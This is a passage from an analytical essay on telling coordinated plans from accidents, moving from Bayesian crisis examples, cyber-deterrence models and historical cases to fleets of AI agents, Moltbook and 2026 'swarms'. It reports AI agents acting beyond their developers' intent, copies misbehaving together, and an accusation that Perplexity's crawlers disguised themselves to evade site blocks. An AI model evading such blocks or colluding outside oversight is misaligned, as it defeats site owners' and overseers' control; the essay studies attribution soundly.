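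The first product is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. For the second, the officials need to know how often B's forces have accidents. In quiet months they have seen about one incident every five days, so they assume an average of 0.2 a day. The chance of no incidents in a day is then *e*^(−0.2) = 0.8187, the chance of one is 0.2 × 0.8187 = 0.1637, and the chance of two is 0.2²/2 × 0.8187 = 0.0164. These add up to 0.99885, which leaves 0.00115 for three or more. Multiplying by 0.9, the prior probability that there is no plan, gives 0.00103. The probability of a plan is therefore 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.00103), or about 0.97.

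But B's forces went on alert this morning. They have more planes in the air than usual, their crews are tired, and their gunners have live ammunition and expect an attack. The true average is now 1.5 incidents a day. The chances of zero, one and two incidents are 0.2231, 0.3347 and 0.2510, so the chance of three or more is 0.1912. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.1720, and the probability of a plan is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.1720), or about 0.15.

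The officials who arrived at 0.97 reasoned correctly, but the average they used had gone out of date overnight. They should have allowed for doubt about that average. If they had given even one chance in ten to an alert having raised it to 1.5, the chance of three or more accidental incidents would have been 0.9 × 0.00115 + 0.1 × 0.1912 = 0.0201, and the probability of a plan would have been 0.62, which is still high but well short of certainty.

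An alert can also raise the probability of a plan, since governments planning hostile action often put their forces on alert first. If the news of B's alert justified doubling the prior to 0.2, the probability of a plan after the incidents would be 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.8 × 0.1912), or 0.28. Crises make both plans and accidents more likely, so an observer who adjusts only for accidents will underestimate the probability of a plan, and one who adjusts only for plans will overestimate it.

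It also matters how the officials came to look at this day. Even at the quiet rate of 0.2 a day, about one year in three will contain at least one day with three or more accidental incidents. An analyst who searches last year's files for the most suspicious day should not be very impressed to find one like this.

The calculation works only if the theory of a plan and the theory of accidents predict different things. An event that is equally likely under both should not change anyone's view of which is right. Jervis gives the example of the German ships that Britain and Norway detected in April 1940. The British and Norwegians expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic, and took their course as confirmation. But the first part of the route was the same for an invasion of Norway, which is what the Germans were doing. Similarly, as long as Hitler demanded only German-speaking areas,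 his demands fitted both unlimited ambitions and a wish only to unite the Germans. His occupation of the Czech lands in 1939 was the first move that fitted only the theory of unlimited ambitions.

### When incidents share a cause

People who see three incidents often reason more crudely than this. They think that because one such accident is unlikely, three on the same day must be practically impossible. They are multiplying the probabilities, which is valid only if the incidents are independent.

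Suppose B has three border posts. Each has a stray incident on 2% of ordinary days and on 40% of alert days, and one day in ten is an alert day. An observer who knows nothing about alerts will see each post have an incident on 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 5.8% of days. If he treats the posts as independent, he gets 0.058³, or about 0.0002, and expects all three to have incidents on the same day about once in 5,000 days. Calculating ordinary and alert days separately gives 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.4³ = 0.0064, or about one day in 156. The coincidence is 33 times as common as he thinks, even though the posts don't communicate with each other.

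This behaviour is correlated because of the alert. Other shared causes include a badly worded order, a rumour, a faulty part in every aircraft or, among AI agents, an underlying model that many of them share. Three incidents on an alert day are less surprising once the observer knows about the alert.

Incidents can also cause one another. A crew that has heard shooting a few miles away is more likely to shoot, and may set off a third crew. The Poisson distribution then understates how often incidents bunch together, even when the daily average is correct. Clarke's bombs did not influence one another in this way.

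### Whether to punish

Whether to punish depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on the probability that a plan exists. As with a suspicious agency deciding whether to react, the harm from each mistake should be weighted by that mistake's probability. If *c* is the harm from punishing a plan that does not exist and *m* is the harm from ignoring a real one, punishing does less expected harm when the probability of a plan is greater than *c*/(*c* + *m*).

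If *c* is 10 and *m* is 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 0.25. The officials in country A should then punish B even if they think there is probably no plan, as long as the probability of one is above 0.25, because ignoring a real plan would be much worse than punishing B wrongly. But the threshold still lies between their two answers.

| | Officials assume 0.2 accidents a day | True average of 1.5 a day |
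|---|---|---|
| Chance of three or more without a plan | 0.00115 | 0.1912 |
| Probability of a plan | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Expected cost of punishing | 0.3 | 8.5 |
| Expected cost of ignoring | 29.0 | 4.5 |
| Better choice | Punish | Hold back |

So the officials punish B because they have misjudged its accident rate. B's leaders, who ordered nothing, now have an unprovoked attack to explain.

Waiting for more incidents would help little. If the alert continues and the next day also brings three or more incidents, the probability of a plan rises only from 0.15 to about 0.21, because the alert explains a second bad day nearly as well as the first. The officials would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as an intercepted order or an incident in a place where an accident would be hard to explain.

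### Taking a plan for an accident or a faction

Observers also make the opposite mistake, attributing a centrally directed act to accident or to a faction. Bundy did this when he blamed Khrushchev's second letter on hard-line colleagues, following a long Western tradition of imagining hard-liners around Soviet leaders.

In August 1942 Churchill flew to Moscow to tell Stalin that Britain and the United States would not land in France that year. The first evening ended warmly, but the next night Stalin was insulting and suggested that the British were afraid to fight the Germans. Churchill reported to London that the most probable explanation was that the Soviet commissars had taken the news worse than Stalin had, and that they might have more power than people supposed. But Averell Harriman, the American envoy at the talks, had seen Stalin go from friendly to abusive and back again during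 negotiations the year before, so Stalin was probably just bargaining.

President Truman had a similar theory. According to Time magazine, he compared Stalin at the 1945 Potsdam conference to Tom Pendergast, the Kansas City political boss who had helped start Truman's career. He later recalled thinking that Stalin would keep his agreements but "had a Politburo on his hands like the 80th Congress", the Republican Congress that had blocked much of Truman's programme. Time remarked that the Politburo was far more subservient than Congress. Soviet archives opened in the 1990s suggest that the Americans had the relationship almost backwards. In the autumn of 1945 Stalin was sending furious telegrams to his foreign minister, Molotov, accusing him of being too soft on the West.

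Churchill and Truman led governments in which colleagues and legislators could obstruct them, and they seem to have assumed that Stalin had the same trouble. This is contrary to Jervis's Hypothesis 9. Their assumption also let them keep believing they could do business with Stalin personally, whatever his government did.

Stalin made use of the opposite mistake, which is to see an adversary as less centralized than it is. At Yalta in February 1945, he told Roosevelt that without territorial concessions in East Asia he would have difficulty explaining a war against Japan to the Soviet people and to the Supreme Soviet, a parliament that approved whatever he put before it. Roosevelt could hardly check whether the Supreme Soviet constrained Stalin as much as he implied. He agreed to most of what Stalin asked for, though he also had other reasons to, since he wanted the Red Army to fight Japan.

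British hopes for moderates around Hitler are harder to judge, because Germany was in fact divided. In the late 1930s some British officials thought economic concessions might strengthen Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the central bank, and Hermann Göring, Hitler's deputy, against more reckless Nazis. After the war began, a German aristocrat told British intelligence that Göring had enough support in the armed forces to overthrow Hitler and was ready to act if he could get acceptable peace terms. The Spectator (1970) reports that the Foreign Office took this "with a great deal of salt". Göring never moved against Hitler in the years when doing so might have ended the war.

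Some Germans were serious about removing Hitler. When their emissaries approached London in 1938, the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, said they reminded him of the Jacobites, the exiles who had plotted to restore James II. Even so, Hoffmann (2009) writes in *The Question of Western Allied Co-operation with the German Anti-Nazi Conspiracy* that the British government was willing until May 1940 to cooperate with Germans who wanted to overthrow Hitler. The bomb that German officers planted at Hitler's headquarters in July 1944 proved that the conspirators were real. But people who disagree with a leader cannot necessarily restrain him. An observer could have been right about the divisions in Berlin and still wrong about who would decide whether to invade Poland.

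The Nazis also invented a faction. In the autumn of 1939, officers of the SS security service posing as representatives of anti-Hitler generals held a series of meetings with two British intelligence officers in the Netherlands. On 9 November they seized both men at Venlo, on the border, and took them into Germany. The trap worked because the British had good reason to look for dissident generals.

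Leaders can exploit the same willingness to believe in division by giving orders in a way that lets them plausibly deny having done so. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) mentions Russia's seizure of Crimea as a case in which it was hard to tell who had started a conventional attack. From late February 2014, soldiers without insignia occupied public buildings and surrounded Ukrainian bases. President Vladimir Putin described them as local self-defence forces and said that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March, and in April Putin acknowledged that Russian servicemen had been there.

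He probably didn't deceive many governments, because the soldiers were too well equipped and disciplined to be a local militia. But a denial can be useful without being believed. If an observer will punish a rival only above a certain level of confidence that the rival is responsible, the rival needs to keep the observer's confidence below that level until the operation is finished. And even a government that is certain may have to persuade allies and voters who are unsure or want an excuse not to act.

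A rival's attacks can also pass for accidents. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme, made centrifuges at Natanz fail over more than a year. Baliga and colleagues recount that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. Centrifuges break down anyway, so a few more breakdowns did not look like an attack. An attacker who knows the victim's usual accident rate can escape notice by raising it only slightly, but this means doing damage slowly.

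### Deterrence when the defender may blame the wrong party

Attribution, which means deciding who did something and on whose authority, is especially difficult with computer attacks. In the early 2000s, intruders copied data from American networks in a series of attacks known as Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* points out that the intruders could have been Chinese civilians acting on their own, or another country's agents making the attacks look Chinese.

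Baliga and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically. A defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives imperfect evidence, and may miss a real attack, blame the wrong party or see an attack where there was none. Retaliation is worth *y* to the defender if the target is guilty, and *y* − 1, which is a loss, if the target is innocent. The defender therefore retaliates against a suspect when the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. This is the threshold *c*/(*c* + *m*) again, with *c* = 1 − *y* and *m* = *y*.

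The main result is that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. Suppose the traces of an attack are three times as likely if B did it as if A did. If A and B attack equally often, the probability that B is guilty is 3/4. If A starts attacking three times as often, the same traces imply only a 1/2 probability that B is guilty. A defender that wants to be 60% sure before retaliating would punish B in the first case but not in the second. A's aggression therefore makes it safer for B to attack, even though B has done nothing to hide its tracks.

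This has a limit, because the defender's suspicion of each attacker depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If they all attack twice as often, none becomes less suspect. This is why Baliga and colleagues find only one equilibrium, while models of crime waves, in which criminals strain police resources, often have several.

Rivals can act strategically in ways that fit together without having a joint plan. In the model, several rivals become more aggressive together without communicating, because each is responding only to how the defender divides its suspicion. A defender that sees this could easily suspect an alliance. The border posts also acted alike, but they were responding to the same outside event, which the rivals in the model are not.

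Russian agencies have tried to make the victims of cyberattacks blame another state or a lone hacker. According to American officials cited by Baliga and colleagues, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a convenient suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. Two years earlier, investigators had first attributed the theft of data from the Democratic National Committee to a lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0, but American authorities later concluded that Guccifer 2.0 was a disguise for Russian security agencies.

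In the model, whether better attribution deters attackers depends on what is improved. Reducing false alarms always helps, because when fewer accidents look like attacks, anything that does look like one is more suspicious. The defender then retaliates more readily, so attackers have more to fear. A government that minimizes its own stray acts loses some cover for deliberate ones, which may be one reason some governments do not try very hard to prevent them.

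Finding more decisive evidence can backfire. In one example, American officials see signs of a North Korean attack after three quarters of real attacks, and a quarter of the time when there was no attack. They retaliate when they think an attack is more likely than not. In equilibrium, North Korea takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack. When the signs appear, there is then exactly a 50% chance that it attacked. The Americans retaliate two thirds of the time they see signs, which is just enough to stop North Korea from attacking more often.

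Suppose the Americans discover a piece of code that only North Koreans use, and find it in a quarter of attacks. When they find it, they are certain of North Korean guilt. When they see the other signs without it, they are less sure, because a real attack might well have contained the code. These weaker signs now appear without the code after only half of real attacks. At the old rate of attack, they would make North Korean guilt just 40% likely, so the Americans would hold back. North Korea takes advantage of this, and the model settles again when North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities. Observers of governments face a similar risk. If they expect a real order to leave a written trace, they may take the lack of one as a sign that a subordinate acted alone, which would benefit leaders who give orders by telephone.

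Detecting more attacks can also do harm if the defender mistakes one attacker for another. In another example, where the countries are only labels for the mathematics, Iran gets better at detecting Israeli attacks, but many of them look Saudi. Iran no longer trusts its evidence against Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia attacks more, which weakens the evidence against Israel. In the end both attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates.

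Baliga and colleagues treat each attacker as a single decision-maker, so their model does not directly cover a disobedient officer. It could probably cover one if the officer and his government counted as two attackers, though the defender often cannot punish one without hurting the other. The main result would then suggest that a government with unruly militias can order attacks more safely than one whose forces always obey, because the defender will partly suspect the militias.

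### Whether assuming a plan is the safer error

Many officials would reply that they know rivals have accidents but prefer to assume the worst. Jervis noted that leaders who overestimate hostility would not necessarily do better if they stopped. They may think the expected harm from an unnecessary arms race is smaller than the expected harm from misjudging an aggressor. Britain and France misjudged Hitler in the 1930s, and Jervis later argued that if they had understood him, they would have fought much earlier, when they might have won quickly and fairly easily.

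The deterrence model also gives this view some support. In the model, when the defender becomes willing to retaliate at a lower probability of guilt, every attacker attacks less often.

But that is an argument for a lower threshold, not for exaggerating the probability of a plan. A threshold of 0.25 already includes the judgement that ignoring a real plan is three times as bad as punishing an imaginary one. If officials also raise their estimate from 0.15 to 0.30 to be on the safe side, they count the same danger twice.

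The threshold also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If *m* stays at 30 but the harm from an unjustified attack is also 30, the threshold rises to 0.5. If that harm is 270, because the rival may reply with nuclear weapons, which Hitler did not have in 1936, the threshold is 0.9. The case for assuming a plan is therefore weakest in the nuclear crises where people are most tempted to assume one.

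Punishing a rival too readily can reduce its incentive to behave. In the model, deterrence depends on the difference between a country's chance of being punished if it attacks and its chance if it doesn't. If a country faces a 90% chance after attacking and a 60% chance after doing nothing, attacking raises its risk by only 30 percentage points. An observer who assumes every accident was ordered raises the chance of punishment without an attack, which makes that difference smaller.

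An observer may also blame the wrong rival. In 1998 the American defence department found intruders in its computer networks while it was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Investigators were right to consider Iraq, which had an obvious motive, but treating Iraqi guilt as the safe assumption could have helped to start a war.

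In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a newspaper-style summary of their findings, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky object to "swinging a big cudgel" at China and Russia after every attack. Doing so tempts other countries to attack, since they can expect someone else to be blamed, and risks escalation against a country that did nothing. Their mathematical paper recommends that a defender commit in advance to retaliating more after some kinds of attack, but perhaps less after those hardest to attribute.

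The defence works much better for precautions than for punishment. Suppose that moving some aircraft out of range would prevent the whole loss of 30 if there is a plan, and cause a loss of only 1 if there isn't. Moving them is then justified when the probability of a plan is above 1/31, or about 0.03. At a probability of 0.15, the officials in country A should quietly move the aircraft without punishing B. They can do this without believing there is a plan, but they should avoid precautions that B could mistake for preparations to attack.

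## When a fleet of AI agents is one actor and when it only looks like one

If someone ordered the incidents, A's officials know to suspect Country B's government. With AI agents, it is often unclear whether anyone could have given an order. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, acts by opening web pages or running code, checks the result and continues. A fleet is many such agents running at once that share a model, an operator or a software framework, whether or not they work together. Some fleets have one person in charge, while others consist of agents whose owners have never heard of one another. An observer therefore has to find out whether a fleet could have a shared plan before trying to work out what that plan is.

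### A test based on interventions

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with its own goal successfully predicts its behaviour. The group does not need a leader. The paper's possible examples include an improvising jazz ensemble and a school of fish avoiding a predator.

The predictions also have to hold when someone interferes with the group, because until then a group with a shared goal can look the same as one without. If someone resets one of a thousand alarm clocks set for seven, the other 999 still ring at seven. When a good restaurant kitchen loses a cook mid-shift, the other cooks divide up her dishes because they are trying to get dinner out.

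Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction to define when a group can be treated as a single agent. Causal abstraction tests whether a simple model of cause and effect can stand in for a detailed one. Here the detailed model contains every member of the group, the simple model replaces them with one agent, and a mapping translates changes to the members into changes to that agent. An analyst can predict the effect of a change in two ways. She can work out what each member would do and summarize the result, or she can translate the change first and work out what the single agent would do. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both methods give the same answer for every change the mapping covers.

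An analyst could describe anything as an agent by assigning it a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. That description can't be proved false because it yields no definite predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore look for "non-trivial" agents, whose way of responding changes when something else in the world changes.

Their main example is a common machine learning design called actor-critic. The actor picks actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic aims only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims for the reward itself, but together they behave like one agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that modeling the pair as one agent is valid for a simple version with a single decision. Inspecting the two parts separately would not reveal the goal that best explains what they do together.

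### Five countries and three ways of voting

They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the total for all five. So citizens gain from some pollution at home, gain less from each extra unit, and suffer from the total. *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The researchers then lowered people's *a*, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form.

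The researchers trained a neural network to learn the dictionary from 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 new ones. For comparison, they calculated the error of always predicting that pollution levels would stay the same as before the changes.

| How a country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error of predicting no change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG voting | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
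| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report how much they gain and lose from pollution, and payments between them remove any advantage from lying. The country then chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility. That total has the same form as one person's utility, so the country behaves exactly like a single agent. The small remaining error presumably comes from the network's training. In median voting, the middle vote wins, and the one-agent model is still a good approximation.

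Under a random dictator, the country draws a citizen by lot and does what he wants. This is the most centrally directed of the three systems, but the next draw picks someone with different preferences, so the country has no stable goal. The poor result is partly expected, because no model that gives a single answer can predict a lottery. In VCG voting, nobody is in charge and the citizens disagree, but the country is as unified as the test allows.

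A fleet can therefore be a collective agent without central direction. If it passes the test, an observer is justified in using a unitary-actor model to predict what it will do next, but passing the test does not show that anyone ordered its past actions. The simulation is also a favorable case, since Jørgensen and colleagues offer it as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism.

### Shared goals and fixed rules

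Members who want the same thing do not necessarily form one agent either. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. But if each assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, they always both choose 1, and the one-agent model becomes valid. So whether a group counts as one agent can depend on how its members reason about one another.

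The paper's Proposition 16 gives conditions that rule out a non-trivial collective agent, meaning one that responds differently to the same inputs in at least some situations. It applies to one-agent models that are valid in the strong sense that every change in the model could be produced by some change to the real world. The conditions are that every member follows a rule that stays fixed whatever else changes, and that the model keeps all the information to which the members respond. The proof compares any two situations. The members' rules are the same in both, so the same inputs lead to the same behaviour. Since the model has lost none of those inputs, its single agent must also respond to them identically in both situations.

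The condition about information matters because observers rarely have all the information. Suppose every agent in a fleet shuts down after a red warning and ignores an amber one, but an outsider can see only that there was a warning. If red warnings become more common, the outsider will see the fleet shut down after a larger share of warnings and may conclude that it has become more cautious, even though its rules haven't changed.

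Whether language-model agents follow fixed rules is debatable. Their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, usually stay the same while they work. But an agent that reads about a change and rewrites its plan has adapted, unless the analyst counts everything it reads as input to a single fixed rule.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more than good predictions before they call a group an agent. As Jørgensen and colleagues summarize it, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both, even if its members do not share those beliefs or desires. A group that votes on each question separately can end up with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose three directors vote on whether sales will fall and whether a fall would require closing a factory. Ana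 and Ben think sales will fall. Ana and Carla think a fall would require closing the factory. Only Ana accepts both claims, so only she votes to close it. The board has then accepted both premises by majority but rejected the conclusion. To reason as one agent, it needs a procedure for such cases.

The simulated countries with VCG voting pass the behavioural test, although nothing in the model represents what a country believes. Outsiders usually cannot inspect a fleet's records, so they often have only its behaviour to judge by. Investigators who can see the records should also ask List and Pettit's questions. A fleet with a shared memory and task list is much closer to their idea of an agent than one whose members only read the same news.

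### Four kinds of fleet

The test is easiest to apply by imagining that somebody blocks one agent, or changes something all the agents share.

| Fleet | If someone blocks one agent | If the shared element changes | Most reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator that assigns work to sub-agents | Another takes over its work | New instructions redirect the whole fleet | One actor, apart from stray acts |
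| A thousand copies of one model serving different customers | The other 999 carry on | An update to the model changes them all | Many actors with the same habits |
| Different firms' agents reacting to one signal | The others carry on, or react to the effect on the market | Without the signal, they stop acting alike | Many actors |
| One company's separate products | Other teams may not notice | Head office can change them all, but slowly | One actor for company policy, several for today's acts |

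Suppose ten agents collect prices from a shop's website, each making 100 requests a day, and the shop blocks three of them. If the agents work for ten different people, the total falls to 700. If one orchestrator runs them all and needs 1,000 prices a day, the other seven will soon be making about 143 requests each. Such an increase is useful evidence of a single actor but not proof, because the three people whose agents were blocked may have hired the other seven.

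Agents from different firms can easily look like a conspiracy when they affect one another through a market. If a price falls and one firm's agent sells, the price falls further and the next firm's agent sells too. Blocking the first sale would then prevent the second, even though the firms had no agreement.

A fleet made up of one company's separate products is the kind most like a government, and Allison's questions about routines and bargaining apply to it almost unchanged. The company could make its search crawler, coding assistant and shopping agent work together, but separate teams usually run them, and the crawler's team may not know what the shopping agent is doing. If a court fines the company, however, all three products may well change within weeks. An observer can therefore treat them as one actor when predicting the response to a fine, but should be more careful about doing so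 when working out who caused a particular incident.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts systems of agents by who governs them. One organization may govern every agent, several may deploy agents under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. A single organization would normally govern both an orchestrator's sub-agents and a company's separate products, but only the sub-agents act as one from day to day. The classification is therefore more useful for identifying who can stop a fleet than for judging whether the fleet has a goal.

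### What copies have in common

Treating AI agents as one actor is more reasonable when they share weights than treating a state as one. The Soviet missile crews in Cuba served in one army under the same orders, yet some let U-2s pass and one fired. Copies of a model are far more alike than those crews were and will usually do much the same thing in the same situation, so an observer can learn a good deal about one copy by watching another.

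This also means that when a copy does something nobody ordered, the company's disavowal may be honest but is less reassuring than a government's. Berlin could hope, when it rebuked Knappe, that another consul would behave better, but a company that shuts down one misbehaving copy and starts another gets the same model back.

Copies of an AI agent can all misbehave at once because of a shared cause, like the border posts on an alert day. If 1,000 officers each fired without orders on one day in 1,000, independently of one another, ten or more would fire on the same day only about once in nine million days. An observer who saw that happen could reasonably suspect an order. If 1,000 copies misbehave just as rarely, but always because of a faulty update they share, all 1,000 misbehave together on one day in 1,000.

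None of this gives the copies a common goal. Each works for its own principal, the person or organization it acts for, and two copies may bargain against each other for a buyer and a seller. They normally have no access to each other's conversations. They might still coordinate without communicating if each reasoned that the other would choose as it did. In the game with 0 and 1, this would get them to the better outcome. Results so far are mixed on whether models do this.

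*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) took its hypothesis from research on people, who tend to cooperate more when their brain activity is more closely synchronized. It paired different models in four games and found that pairs with similar internal representations cooperated more. In three of the games, the players saw each other's choice and reasoning after every round, so similar models may have cooperated more simply because they could follow each other's reasoning more easily.

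*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten cooperation games. For 16 of them, it compared how often a model cooperated with a copy of itself and with other models. Most cooperated with others about as often as with a copy, or less. Where they cooperated less with others, the cause could be reciprocity rather than loyalty among copies. Anthropic's most advanced models always cooperated with a program that always cooperated, and cooperated much less with one that never did. A model that reciprocates like this will cooperate with its copy even if it doesn't know it is playing a copy. The same study found that DeepSeek's R1 was more cooperative than its V3, so two models from the same company don't necessarily behave alike.

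*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) comes closest to testing whether believing it is playing itself changes how a model acts. In its game, players decide over several rounds how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Some models were told only that they were playing another AI agent, while others were told that they were playing themselves. Compared with the first group, models told they were playing themselves contributed less when instructed to put the common good first and more when instructed to look after their own interests, though Llama 4 fitted neither pattern. If copies naturally acted as one agent, believing they faced a copy should have raised contributions under both instructions.

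These were short games between a few players, so they are weak evidence of how a thousand agents would behave over a month of work. The results suggest that copies will behave alike and perhaps cooperate a little more readily than strangers, but not that they will have a joint plan.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion forum for AI agents. People could read it but not join. Within days, agents had written about their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. To many readers it looked like a movement, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

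*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes two findings that quickly discredited that picture. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

Li then tried to work out which accounts people were prompting. OpenClaw, the software behind the agents, wakes each one on a schedule, every four hours or more, to look at the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, but a person may prompt it at any time. For every account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours score about 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 1, 14 and 0.5 hours have the same average but score about 1.44.

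Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an agent can wake on schedule and not post. If it posts on each visit with probability *p*, its score will be about √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits. An agent that posts on half of its visits scores about 0.71 and falls in the middle group, even though nobody prompted it. A long interruption can raise a regular agent's score even more. Ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 48 hours give a score of about 1.6, so an analyst has to exclude any period when the site was down.

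A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours from 31 January, and owners then had to log their agents in again by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li takes this as the main confirmation that irregular timing indicates human prompting, since people who were actively using their agents would notice the restart first. But Li also reports that autonomous accounts made up an unusually large share, 47.9%, of those active from 3 to 6 February, and attributes this to their needing no reconfiguring and resuming before their owners did. The figures cover different periods, so both may be correct, but the explanations contradict each other. Li also acknowledges having no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous to check the method against, and 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify.

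Li traced six famous themes to the first account that had posted about each, and found that none was clearly autonomous. This is weak evidence, because timing could classify only four of those accounts, and four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴). The decline in manifestos against humanity, from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, is better evidence. It suggests that people had been sustaining them, although jokes can also lose popularity within a week. The "my human" language, used in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown, came from a file of instructions that Moltbook supplied and thousands of agents had read.

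Moltbook also had some real central direction, though it attracted much less attention. Four accounts, one of them called EnronEnjoyer, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those Li analysed. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. The gap alone does not prove this, because unrelated bots that react to every new post would also comment close together. It is harder to explain without a single operator why 99.8% of the four accounts' dated comments appeared on one day, 5 February. But their comments were more varied than usual, which Li concedes is evidence against a single operator, unless that operator deliberately varied the prompts.

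A few days later, Moltbook's agents appeared even more unified. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that on 9 February 356,389 posts, or 96% of the day's total, followed one template for creating and trading a digital token. Because that is a share of posts, it doesn't show how many agents or people were behind them. The posts could have come from many owners chasing the same token or from a few owners with many accounts. There was also little conversation. Over the whole month, only 2.9% of pairs of agents that interacted commented on each other's posts, and 65.6% of posts received no comments. Some agents complained about the token posts, which would be unusual in a united movement.

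*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reviews other analyses, which found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, suggesting that people triggered much of it. Many of the 1.5 million accounts may also have come from a single network source, and some commentators thought the site was a small set of bots repeating themselves. If so, parts of Moltbook were more centralized than Li's account of scattered prompters suggests, but a person running a script controlled them, rather than a leader among the agents.

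### Whose requests were they?

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, faced a more practical version of the same problem in August 2025. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising the programs it uses to fetch web pages.

Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, posted the standard notice asking all automated visitors to stay away, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers. When it blocked a declared crawler, Cloudflare also saw requests labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, sent from internet addresses outside Perplexity's published list. It counted 20–25 million requests a day from the declared crawler and 3–6 million from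 the disguised one.

Cloudflare blocked one part of a suspected fleet and watched whether another part took over, which is close to the kind of intervention that Jørgensen and colleagues' test requires. When it did the same with ChatGPT, the requests stopped and no other crawler appeared.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with somebody else. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports that the company attributed the 3–6 million requests to BrowserBase, a service that runs web browsers for other companies. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would be at most 1.5% of the traffic in question.

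Both companies may be partly right. The test sites are good evidence that something fetched forbidden pages on Perplexity's behalf, since hardly anyone else had reason to know the sites existed. But they do not show who sent millions of requests to tens of thousands of other sites. Cloudflare attributed those requests to Perplexity by a technical fingerprint, and different customers of one browser service might well leave similar fingerprints. In that case, Cloudflare would have been right about the test sites but would also have blamed Perplexity for requests made by many unrelated companies.

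Perplexity also argued that users drove its requests. If someone asks about a page and an agent fetches it, the agent is arguably acting for that user. But users do not choose whether the agent identifies itself accurately, so the company or its contractor would be responsible for any disguise.

Perplexity was no more careful about Cloudflare's motives. In a statement quoted by Daring Fireball (2025), it narrowed the matter down to "two possible explanations": Cloudflare had wanted publicity, or it had made an embarrassing mistake in analysing traffic. Perplexity left out the possibility that Cloudflare was right. It also overlooked that one team at Cloudflare could have made an honest mistake that another was happy to publicize.

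### The swarms of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, journalists were calling such fleets "swarms", a word CBS News explained in *What is an "AI swarm"*. The word suggests that the agents act together, and sometimes they do. In September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had cooperated on a public website in ways their developers did not intend. It concluded that they were probably distinct from the swarm that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

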